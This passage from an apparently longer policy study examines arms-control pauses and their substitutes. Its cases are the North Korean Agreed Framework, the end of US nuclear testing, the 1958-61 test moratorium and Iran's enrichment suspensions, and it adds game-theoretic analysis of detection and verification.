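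The American promise was weaker. The day before the signing, President Clinton wrote to Kim Jong Il that if the reactors or the oil were not delivered for reasons outside North Korea's control, he would use "the full powers of my office" to provide them. In Pollack's text of the letter, this promise is "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Within weeks the Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of both houses.

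The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to supply North Korea with oil and reactors. KEDO depended on contributions that governments approved year by year. GAO found that KEDO delivered the annual quota of 500,000 tonnes of oil by the October deadline in 1996, but finished the 1997 quota in January 1998 and the 1998 quota in February 1999. No oil arrived in some months, while 103,500 tonnes, over a fifth of the annual quota, arrived in October 1996.

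A shortage of money was the main cause. At a 1998 hearing (*Senate Hearing 105-652*), a U.S. senator complained that KEDO could buy little more oil because it owed $47 million from earlier years. Japan had put up $19 million as collateral for KEDO's loans, but this gave North Korea nothing to keep if deliveries failed. North Korean officials pressed for fixed dates. In February 1999 KEDO gave them a provisional timetable for the first time, but warned that the timetable depended on funding from several legislatures.

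The quantities were nonetheless almost exactly right. North Korea was due 3.15 million tonnes by October 2001, and KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) records that about 3.10 million had arrived by the end of that December. The rest came in February. North Korea then had about 296,000 tonnes in its tanks, which was close to their stated capacity and nearly eight months' supply at its recent rate of use. That stock was the best-assured part of the package. It also worried the Americans, because nobody monitored the oil in storage. State Department officials told GAO that perhaps 5% of deliveries had gone to unauthorised uses.

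The reactors fell years behind schedule. KEDO signed the main construction contract, worth about $4.2 billion, in December 1999. According to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, excavation for the buildings began in September 2001 and workers poured the foundations in August 2002, about a year before the first reactor was supposed to be running. By then the expected completion date was 2008, and Nuclear Engineering International's *KEDO to be delayed* reported that even this would slip unless North Korea let inspectors start verifying its stock of nuclear material. At a 10% discount rate, the five-year delay had already cut the reactors' value to North Korea by two-fifths.

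North Korea caused some of the delay itself. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in a dispute over their contract, and KEDO's contractor brought in some 430 Uzbeks. Each side could also cite the other's slowness as a reason for its own. Under the agreement, KEDO could not deliver key nuclear parts until North Korea had accounted for its past plutonium work, and North Korea did not have to do that until a "significant portion" of the project was complete.

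The deal collapsed after American intelligence concluded in the summer of 2002 that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, which would give it a second route to a bomb. That October the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. In November KEDO's board suspended the oil shipments, starting with December's, and said in a statement that future relations depended on the "complete and permanent elimination" of North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors from Yongbyon at the end of December, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted the site.

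KEDO had meanwhile adopted what Brookings (2006) calls an "invisible slowdown" of the reactor work. It suspended construction that December and abandoned the project in 2006. According to Kerr's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*, Washington had repeatedly urged the board to end the project while Seoul resisted. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

### Who broke the deal?

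President Bush gave the American version in March 2003, when he said the United States had honoured its side of the agreement and North Korea had not. The Washington Examiner's *Whose fault is it the last North Korean nuclear agreement didn't work?* goes further, claiming that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan was sharing centrifuge designs with North Korea even as it signed the agreement.

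The History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* presents the opposing case. Washington got the freeze, which it wanted most, at the start. It then supplied oil late, let the reactors fall behind schedule, kept most sanctions in place until June 2000 and made little progress towards normal relations. On this account, North Korea threatened in 1997 to break the accord and began seeking enrichment technology soon afterwards. In October 2000 the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent towards the other, but little more than a year later Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". North Korea's leaders therefore faced Pauly's dilemma when judging whether compliance would bring safety.

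The charge that promised benefits were not delivered is weak for the oil but strong for the reactors and normal relations. The Congressional Research Service (2005) lists American payments to KEDO rising from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002, the year the deal collapsed. But late oil could not make up for a missing power station, and neither oil nor a power station could replace an end to hostility.

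North Korea's enrichment work was a breach too. The Agreed Framework froze only the plutonium facilities, but it also committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants. What North Korea admitted in 2002 is less clear. American officials said that Kang Sok Ju, the first vice foreign minister, had acknowledged a secret programme, and North Korea denied it. The Korea Times (2010) reports an account by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi in which Kang asked what was wrong with having such a programme and claimed a right to one. That response is hard to classify as either a confession or a denial.

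An enrichment programme already under way in 1994 could not have been a response to broken promises, so the start date matters. Pollack reports that American intelligence thought the work most likely began in the late 1990s and, in November 2002, that the plant was at least three years from operating. That timing fits equally well with North Korea having begun to doubt that the promises would be kept and building new insurance, or having always meant to cheat and only then finding a supplier.

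Pollack blames both governments. Each was dissatisfied with the accord by 2002, and the intelligence gave each a reason to treat its own obligations as void. This seems the best reading of the record, partly because senior Bush officials had acknowledged in 2001 that North Korea was meeting its obligations under the agreement. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, a considerable achievement given how poorly the substitute was assured. Volpe suggests it lasted partly because the North Korean regime's survival depended for a time on the imported energy.

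### The end of American nuclear testing

The United States gave up explosive nuclear tests without relying on anyone to deliver a replacement. It carried out the last of its 1,054 tests on 23 September 1992. Days later a new law imposed a nine-month halt and allowed at most fifteen more tests before a general end to testing in 1996. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the laboratories never conducted any of the fifteen permitted tests.

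Scientists had used nuclear tests to learn whether a design worked and whether a fault found in an ageing warhead mattered. In late 1993 Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program to obtain that knowledge by other means. Technicians dismantle sample warheads every year and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical change. Powerful X-ray machines photograph the implosion of dummy warhead cores, and physicists in Nevada use explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Supercomputers use these results and the records of past tests to calculate how a weapon would behave. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at tiny capsules of hydrogen fuel to reproduce some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear explosion. In December 2022 it first produced more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

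When Clinton announced in August 1995 that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, he attached six conditions, known as the safeguards. The United States would

- run the stewardship programme,
- maintain modern weapons laboratories,
- keep the basic ability to resume testing,
- improve the monitoring of other countries' tests,
- continue to gather intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, and
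- be prepared to leave the treaty if the president learned that a weapon type critical to the deterrent could no longer be certified as safe and reliable.

The stewardship programme and the laboratories replaced the service that testing had provided. The ability to resume and the exit clause were insurance, and the monitoring and intelligence gathering reduced the risk that a rival would test in secret. The safeguards did little to replace bargaining weight, but the United States may not have needed much. It had conducted more tests than any other country, so a general ban would preserve its lead in test data.

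For some time, people disagreed about whether the substitute was good enough. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and some opponents argued that stewardship had not proved itself. Ten years later JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, concluded that refurbishment could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence. The directors of the weapons laboratories assess the stockpile every year, and none of their assessments has led to renewed testing. This is good evidence, though the directors also run the programme, and nobody can check their verdict against a test explosion.

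France insisted on collecting more data before it stopped testing, so in effect it had part of the substitute before it gave up the capability. It had paused testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Chirac announced a final series of up to eight tests in the South Pacific, partly to certify a new warhead and partly to calibrate the simulations that would replace testing. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, amid boycotts and riots in Tahiti. It then signed the treaty, dismantled its test site and built its own simulation programme around a large laser near Bordeaux.

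The halt has become less secure since then. The treaty has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would cover the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion. President Putin told officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret explosive test in 2020, which China denied. As of that month, the United States had not resumed explosive testing.

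Trump cited other countries' actions as his reason and did not claim that American warheads had become unreliable. Stewardship had provided the knowledge that once came from tests, but it could not send rivals the same signal, and this created the pressure to resume testing.

### A substitute the holder builds itself

In the North Korean case, the substitute depended on the US Congress, the South Korean and Japanese parliaments, the price of oil and the goodwill of a new president. The American laboratories also needed funding every year, but from a legislature that wanted the weapons to work. The laser in California would have kept operating even if Russia or China had broken a promise. When the holder builds and controls the substitute, it doesn't have to trust the other side to deliver anything, and the assurance dilemma hardly arises because the demander has nothing to withhold.

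The American case looks better in this comparison partly because the United States had easier circumstances. Nobody was threatening it with sanctions or attack, and it could draw on decades of test data and a budget of several billion dollars a year. North Korea had no realistic prospect of building light-water reactors by itself. For a poorer holder, the nearest equivalent is a substitute that the demander pays for early and the holder then owns and operates.

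Controlling the substitute also doesn't commit a country to the pause. The United States and North Korea both kept the means to resume, and differed mainly in how quickly they could do so. North Korea restarted Yongbyon within months, whereas American officials have long estimated that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years. Other governments would therefore have had much more warning of an American resumption than Washington had of a North Korean one.

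### Does a good substitute defeat the purpose?

If a substitute does everything the holder valued in the original capability, it may also preserve what the other side feared. India's negotiators made this complaint in 1996, when India refused to sign the test-ban treaty. They argued that the treaty banned explosions but left the nuclear powers free to refine their weapons in laboratories. They had a point, since the stewardship programme exists to keep an arsenal usable.

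Defenders of the treaty can reply that the nuclear powers would not have accepted a ban without stewardship, so the realistic alternative was more testing. Simulation is also better at maintaining tested designs than at proving radically new ones, so the substitute worked somewhat like a freeze on weapon designs. This was very useful to a government worried about an arms race but of little use to one that wanted the arsenals gone.

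A demander can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a substitute that provides the service in a less dangerous form. Light-water reactors produce plutonium, but operators have to shut them down to remove the fuel, and inspectors can easily notice a shutdown. North Korea would also have depended on foreign suppliers for new fuel. Separating the service from the danger is much harder when the same machine produces both the useful and the dangerous output, as centrifuges do and frontier AI models may.

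## What makes a temporary pause credible to both sides?

Each day of the pause, a holder that receives a good substitute still has to decide whether to leave its capability idle, and the demander has to decide whether to keep delivering the substitute. When two rivals both stop, there may be no substitute, and each relies on the other's restraint. The pause is credible if both sides would continue to choose it, given what each expects the other to do.

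### When keeping the pause is the better choice

A side's payoff is C if both sides pause, R if both carry on, and T if it alone carries on and nobody notices. Suppose, for example, that T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1.

Both sides must prefer a mutual pause to an arms race. A government that expects to win the race may not, and it will then refuse a pause however good the inspection is. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about specialists who concentrate on verification, arguing that two adversaries must first be open to a deal in principle. They can want the deal for different reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements served disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival at the same time.

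Even if both prefer mutual restraint, each would do better still by cheating unnoticed. Suppose the other side detects cheating with probability p and then resumes, so that both get R. The cheater expects (1 − p)T + pR, and honesty pays at least as well when

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With the example's numbers, p must be at least one half. The table shows how this threshold moves.

| Situation | T | C | Payoff if caught | Detection probability needed |
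|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cheating brings a larger prize | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A substitute makes restraint more attractive | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| The cheater keeps a little of its lead when caught | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The cheater keeps most of its lead when caught | 5 | 3 | 4 | none is enough |

Detection does not have to be certain. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), Christian Herter, the American secretary of state from 1959, would have accepted an "imperfect" inspection system for a nuclear test ban because it would still discourage cheating, while conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one. By the arithmetic above, Herter had the better argument, unless the gain from cheating was very large.

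The last row of the table is more worrying. If detection comes so late that the cheater keeps most of what it gained, even certain detection won't deter it. In his 1998 article, Fearon derives the longest delay that a deal can tolerate. Let a be what a side gains per year while it cheats unnoticed, z what the deal is worth to it per year, c what a year of mutual activity costs it, and r its discount rate. Cheating does not pay as long as the delay before the other side responds is no longer than

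(1/r) × ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

If r is 10%, c is 1 and the two sides split a yearly benefit of 1 equally, a deal survives a detection delay of nearly seven years when a is 2, but only about nine months when a is 20. An uneven split makes the deal more fragile. When a is 2, a side that gets only 0.2 of the benefit will cheat if it expects to go unnoticed for more than about five years. These figures overstate the delay a deal could survive, because in the model the wronged side can punish the cheater forever and neither side can win a decisive victory.

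Detection also deters cheating only if the wronged side acts on it. If that side resumes with probability q after catching a violation, and otherwise lets the cheater carry on, pq must be at least one half to deter cheating. A side that notices 80% of violations but responds to only 60% of those falls just short, at 0.48. The wronged side may hesitate because resuming is unpopular or expensive, or it may no longer have the staff and equipment to resume.

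### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A state can make its cheating easier to detect by letting the other side inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states rarely do this. In their model, one state can arm and another can monitor it. The arming state can remain closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, or it can admit inspectors. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming unprofitable, which is the detection condition again. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learned in an attack or an arms race.

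These requirements can conflict. In the earlier example, the level of inspection, p, must be at least one-half to deter cheating. Suppose the inspecting side gets 3 from the deal and would get 1 + 3p by exploiting what its inspectors learned. It keeps the deal as long as p is no more than two-thirds, so any level between one-half and two-thirds works. If inspectors learn more at each level, so that exploiting it would bring 1 + 5p, the inspecting side breaks the deal once p exceeds 0.4. No deal is then possible, because deterring cheating still requires a p of at least one-half.

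Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of any arming at once and respond exactly as it would have with no deal, and meanwhile both would save the cost of an arms race. This result is less reassuring for a mutual pause, because a state that has let its own capability run down responds more slowly than it would have without the deal, even if it learns of the violation immediately.

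The trade-off is worst for small items that a state can make quickly at many sites, or that look like civilian goods, because inspectors must search more places and look more closely. It also depends on what else inspectors would see. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has less to hide than one whose army runs the relevant factories and guards the regime.

Iraq had a great deal to hide in the 1990s, even though it had no active weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed those programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and inspectors wanted access to palaces he lived in. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections that threatened Saddam most, and high-level American officials took this as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if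 inspections had not endangered his rule, Saddam would have had no grounds for keeping inspectors out of any site, and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their argument attributes a lot to one mechanism, but the pattern of obstruction fits it well.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. American officials devised a narrower scheme that gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile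 was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the arrangement good enough and signed the treaty.

States can also ask a third party to inspect and to report only whether there has been a violation. Each side must then trust the inspectors to report the other's violations and to keep everything else they learn secret. The American use of the UN's inspectors in Iraq shows why a state might doubt that they will keep its secrets. Better remote sensing avoids this problem. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites are the main reason the superpowers could agree in the early 1970s to limit strategic missiles, after similar talks in 1964 had failed. States can also ban the civilian version of a technology along with the military one, so that inspectors need not tell them apart. This is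 unattractive because governments want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*).

Maurer's emphasis on advantage suggests a different explanation, that a state that expects to gain from arming does not want limits. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest cost. Their argument holds if the rival would concede in a treaty what it expects to lose in a race, but rivals often disagree about who would win. Their three groups of cases cover about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and Soviet deliberations are harder to study than American ones. The trade-off seems to explain which weapons states limited, and how they inspected them, better than it explains every failure to agree.

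Inspection is also riskier for the holder under a temporary pause than under a lasting treaty. If the talks collapse, the holder can restart its machines, but the other side keeps whatever its inspectors learned.

### Building the pause

Negotiators can make restraint safer through the terms of the pause itself, though each of the usual devices creates a weakness of its own.

Matched restart times guard against one side resuming while the other is still getting ready. Suppose the side that breaks the pause needs x months to prepare and the other needs y. The other side notices these preparations d months after they begin and takes e months to decide on a response. The first side then has the field to itself for

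d + e + y − x months

If both sides need six months to restart, and the wronged side takes one month to notice a violation and one to decide on a response, the violator's lead is two months. But if the wronged side notices nothing until the activity resumes, the lead is seven months, one to decide and six to restart. So matched restart times help only if preparations are visible; otherwise each side's safety depends on how fast it can restart. The lead also has to be shorter than the response window. To restart quickly, both sides have to keep staff and sites ready, which is expensive and may look like preparation for a breakout.

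A fixed end date protects the holder from a pause that becomes permanent, but it also gives both sides a reason to wait. The holder can concede nothing, prepare for the final day and then resume at full speed. Cheating also becomes more tempting near the end, when the cheater has little future cooperation left to lose. Fearon thinks theorists should not make much of this "last-period effect", since it can disappear if the parties do not both know which period is the last. An option to renew creates that kind of uncertainty. But if renewal is routine, the pause is effectively indefinite, and if every renewal needs fresh consent, the side that would lose less from a lapse can demand concessions in return for agreeing.

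Both sides also need a precise list of what must stop, so that neither can claim to have misunderstood and either can tell a violation from a permitted activity. But a precise list also makes clear what each side may still do. The interwar naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. A longer list closes more of these gaps but requires more inspection, which brings back the trade-off with security.

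When neither side wants to be exposed all at once, they can stop in small reciprocal steps. Suppose the earlier example is divided into ten equal steps, and in each one a lone cheater gets 0.5, mutual restraint brings each side 0.3 and mutual activity brings 0.1. A side that cheats at the fourth step gains 0.2, even if nobody notices until the step is over, but then loses 0.2 on each of the remaining six. Cheating at the tenth step forfeits no later gains, so the parties should not leave the most valuable item until last. Small steps can also work against the weaker party. In Fearon's model of territorial bargaining, the stronger state takes everything in slices too small to be worth fighting over. A holder that stops in stages should therefore insist on getting something in return at every stage.

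Snapback is a rule that automatically restores earlier sanctions or freedoms after a violation. It raises q, the chance that detection leads to a response, and leaves less room for the hesitation that Schelling warned about. Its main danger is a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms grow more likely, because a side that complies may be punished anyway. A party that has tired of the deal may also look for a pretext to trigger the rule. Snapback rarely protects both sides equally. A government can reimpose sanctions by signing an order, but a holder that regains the right to run its centrifuges may need a year to restart them. Unless the holder can restart quickly, snapback gives it little protection.

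### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried a pause in nuclear testing with almost none of these features. By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he and his secretary of state thought a moratorium would improve the country's image. His defence officials and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally, which put the US government under great political pressure.

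That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to monitor a ban. The scientists concluded, as Burr and Montford recount, that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing. As part of a later agreement, he would renew the halt year by year if inspectors were in place and wider disarmament talks were making progress. The offer had a fixed term with conditional renewal, but the governments never reached the agreement that was to contain the renewal terms. The moratorium rested on separate declarations by the three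 governments, and no common text defined a test or a violation.

All three countries tested hurriedly in September and October. The Soviet Union went on testing for some days after the talks opened on 31 October. Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the offer anyway. His restraint probably saved the moratorium, since the Soviet Union soon stopped too. It also showed that one side could violate a pause without drawing a response.

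The negotiators spent most of the next three years on inspection. American underground tests in October 1958 seemed to show that the Geneva system would detect less than the experts had thought, a conclusion that Burr and Montford call mistaken. American scientists also suggested that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge cavity, though Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, estimated that the hole alone would cost $20–50 million.

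By the early 1960s the United States typically demanded 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, enough to check a fifth of the seismic events that instruments could not identify. If every inspection of a real test exposed it, a country that tested four times would have about a 59% chance of being caught, which is above the threshold in the earlier example. With the three inspections that the Soviet Union usually offered, inspectors could check only about 3% of these events, and a country would have to test secretly 23 times before its chance of being caught rose above one half. The difference between the two numbers was therefore substantial, though by the end of 1962 American officials thought eight to ten inspections would be enough.

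Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applied here too. Eisenhower wanted inspection partly to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

### An end date that nobody used

Eisenhower extended the original one-year testing halt to 31 December 1959. Earlier that December, his senior officials met to discuss what should follow, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records how unsure they were that the United States could ever resume testing. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said there was no evidence of secret Soviet underground tests. Herter suggested privately continuing the halt week by week while publicly keeping the right to test. Vice President Nixon replied that this could become an indefinite moratorium, since the president was about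 to return from a tour as a sort of "prince of peace" and could hardly order tests within sixty days. Gordon Gray, the president's national security adviser, wondered whether the country would in practice never resume, in which case it already had an "uncontrolled moratorium".

American officials could not agree on what the pause covered. The Defense Department wanted to run warhead safety experiments that might release a little nuclear energy. Herter and Kistiakowsky were willing to call these experiments, but John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared that newspapers would call them weapons tests. McCone also warned that the laboratories and the stockpile would deteriorate during the years it would take to install an inspection system. He pointed out that Britain did not need its own tests because it got enough information from the Americans.

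On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the voluntary halt to nuclear testing would expire two days later (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). The United States considered itself "free to resume" but promised to announce any resumption first. It didn't resume when the halt expired, so from January 1960 the American pause had no end date or conditions, only a promise to give notice.

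In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty and left the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests for a summit in Paris. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

### The Soviet resumption

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and carried out more than 40 tests in two months, including one of 58 megatons. In an address on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy said the Soviets had been preparing in secret for many months while the negotiators were still meeting in Geneva (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962).

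Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and these began in the middle of the month. He announced preparations for atmospheric tests only on 2 November, and on 2 March he announced that the tests would start in late April. The Soviet Union therefore had nearly eight months in which it alone could test in the atmosphere. With Soviet preparations hidden until the first explosion, the earlier formula gives this lead as the American decision time plus the American restart time. The decision took roughly two months, up to the November announcement, and the restart took roughly six. This division is approximate because Kennedy was still reviewing whether to test while the preparations went on.

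Kennedy said the Soviet Union's autumn tests had not given it nuclear superiority, but had provided data its laboratories could use over the next two or three years. He said a further series could become dangerous if the West made no progress of its own. The West therefore had longer than the eight-month lag in which to respond. The same lag would be far more serious with a technology that could give one side a decisive advantage in six months.

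Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected another halt in which the United States would stay constantly ready to resume, an option his administration had studied and found "impossible of execution". He said that leading scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stay on alert waiting for another country to break an agreement.

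### Readiness as the price of the 1963 treaty

Negotiators eventually avoided the inspection problem by narrowing the ban. In February 1960, Eisenhower had already proposed ending tests in every environment that could be effectively controlled (*The President's News Conference*, 1960). The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, which made on-site verification unnecessary, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. Although the treaty was a lasting limit on some tests rather than a pause, the American military judged it with the events of 1961 in mind.

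The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists four criteria for the treaty. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance. Withdrawal must be simple. If the treaty does not fully meet the first two criteria, it must bring compensating benefits elsewhere.

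The Chiefs thought the United States would not catch up with the Soviet Union in very large weapons, but that a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing and a slower spread of nuclear weapons would compensate for this. They considered the Soviet Union's potential gains from cheating a relatively minor factor. In the detection condition, this corresponds to a T only a little above C. If T is 3.5 instead of 5, a detection probability of one-fifth is enough.

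They worried more about an "abrupt abrogation" followed by a large series of atmospheric tests, which is what had happened in 1961. The treaty let a party leave on 90 days' notice, but the right to leave would be of little use to a country that was not ready to test. The Chiefs therefore made their support conditional on four safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests,
- modern laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists,
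- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and
- better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes how these conditions won Senate support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances on 10 September 1963, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

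Eighteen months earlier, Kennedy had said that laboratories could not stay ready during a halt. The safeguards avoided this problem because the halt was partial. Underground tests gave the scientists real work and kept their skills current, while a full moratorium would have left them waiting. These tests also let the arms race continue, and Burr and Montford point out that the treaty made them routine. Reassuring the military this way meant giving up much of what supporters of a complete ban had wanted.

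Readiness to resume atmospheric tests didn't last either, because it was expensive and underground tests proved more useful than expected. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement from prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress barred any spending on that capability.

### Did the pause fail, or did American readiness?

The events of 1961 made American officials wary of unverified moratoriums for years afterward. In March 1977, when the government was considering talks on a complete test ban, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised it to avoid any unverified or unilateral moratorium, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980).

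But the kind of verification the negotiators discussed would probably not have saved this moratorium. The control posts were meant to detect explosions, and the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. Washington missed the preparations, which neither side had promised to forgo. Eisenhower had said that American weapons research would continue during the halt. Inspectors near the Soviet test sites might have noticed something, but under the proposals their job was to investigate suspicious tremors, not watch for convoys and drilling rigs.

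Unequal readiness is a better explanation of why the resumption hurt the United States than of why the Soviet Union resumed. Burr and Montford point to pressure for testing on both sides, and Khrushchev faced pressure from his own military during the Berlin crisis. If the Americans had been able to test in the atmosphere within two months, he would have gained less by going first, but nobody can say whether that would have stopped him. The later American halt has lasted since 1992 even though the United States would be slow to resume, which also suggests that readiness isn't the whole explanation. A slow restart seems to do the most harm when a rival badly wants to resume.

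The pause held for nearly three years without a treaty, inspectors or an agreed definition of a test, and at the end of 1959 the CIA had no sign of cheating. The best explanation is that the three governments had a reason to stop testing but no terms that bound them when that reason weakened, and that poor American readiness then made the breakdown more damaging. This is one case, and much of the evidence comes from American officials. Kennedy had reason to stress Soviet deceit because he was justifying an unpopular decision to test in the atmosphere.

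In January 1963, Kennedy postponed underground tests while American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Washington and New York (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). This time he tied the pause to that round of talks, kept the test programme ready to resume "at any time" and ruled out another indefinite moratorium.

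## What happened when Iran was asked to suspend enrichment?

Other governments have asked Iran to stop enriching uranium in three rounds of talks, beginning in 2003, 2013 and 2025. Iran had no rival that would stop alongside it, so anything it got in return had to come from the governments asking.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas so that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts to the wall. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, because a plant reaches the higher level by passing the gas through centrifuges more times.

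| | 2003–2006 | 2013–2016 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | At first the running and installing of centrifuges; from November 2004 also their manufacture and uranium conversion | Enrichment above 5% and the growth of the enrichment plants | Nothing under a lasting agreement; Washington wanted all enrichment to end |
| **For how long** | About two years, with a lapse in 2004; conversion for under nine months | Two years, with renewals | A 60-day period for talks ran out in August 2026 |
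| **What Iran got** | Protection from the UN Security Council, then talks about later benefits | Sanctions relief, partly in instalments | A promise of sanctions waivers |
| **Who checked** | IAEA inspectors | IAEA inspectors, with daily access to the enrichment plants | Unsettled |
| **How it ended** | Iran resumed the work | A final agreement replaced it | No final agreement by early December 2026 |

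### The narrow suspension of 2003

By the autumn of 2003 Iran had good reason to want a deal. An exile group had exposed two of Iran's secret nuclear sites, and American troops had overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq. In September the IAEA's board adopted a resolution that, in the words of Iran's chief negotiator Hassan Rouhani, took the country "to the doorstep of the UN Security Council".

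In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, a speech to senior officials, Rouhani (2005) describes the bargain he made with the British, French and German foreign ministers in Tehran that October. He asked whether they would resist American pressure to send Iran's case to the Council if Iran disclosed its past nuclear work, and they promised they would. Iran then made the disclosure, announced it would accept wider inspections and suspended part of its fuel work. In November the United States pressed for a referral, with support from Australia, South Korea and Japan, but the three Europeans blocked it.

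Iran therefore got its main benefit within weeks, from governments that could deliver it through their own diplomacy. That quick benefit may explain less of Iran's decision than it seems to, because Rouhani also says that Iran's leaders had decided to take the same steps even if the talks failed.

The Tehran agreement left the definition of enrichment to the IAEA. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, chose a narrow one, which covered installing, testing and running centrifuges and building or operating a plant to separate isotopes. Peter Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA at the time, writes in *Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?* that this definition left Iran free to go on making centrifuges and to finish a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium ore into the gas used in centrifuges.

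Iran used this freedom to advance its nuclear program during the talks. *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* (Kane, 2006) quotes a speech in which Rouhani said that technicians were installing equipment at Isfahan while he talked to the Europeans, and that the "calm environment" of the talks had let them finish. Iran had about 150 centrifuges when the negotiations began and about 500 working ones when he spoke. He said Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems left. Rouhani ended the speech by sending his audience to break the Ramadan fast. Ramadan ended just before the Paris Agreement of 15 November 2004, so he was describing the first suspension, not the wider one that followed.

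Kane reads the speech as confirmation that Iran used the talks as a smokescreen. Jenkins answers that there was no deceit, because the agreement permitted the work. Both can be right, because Iran kept to the terms and still improved its position while the Europeans negotiated. Rouhani was also defending the suspension against critics at home, so he had a reason to make these gains sound large.

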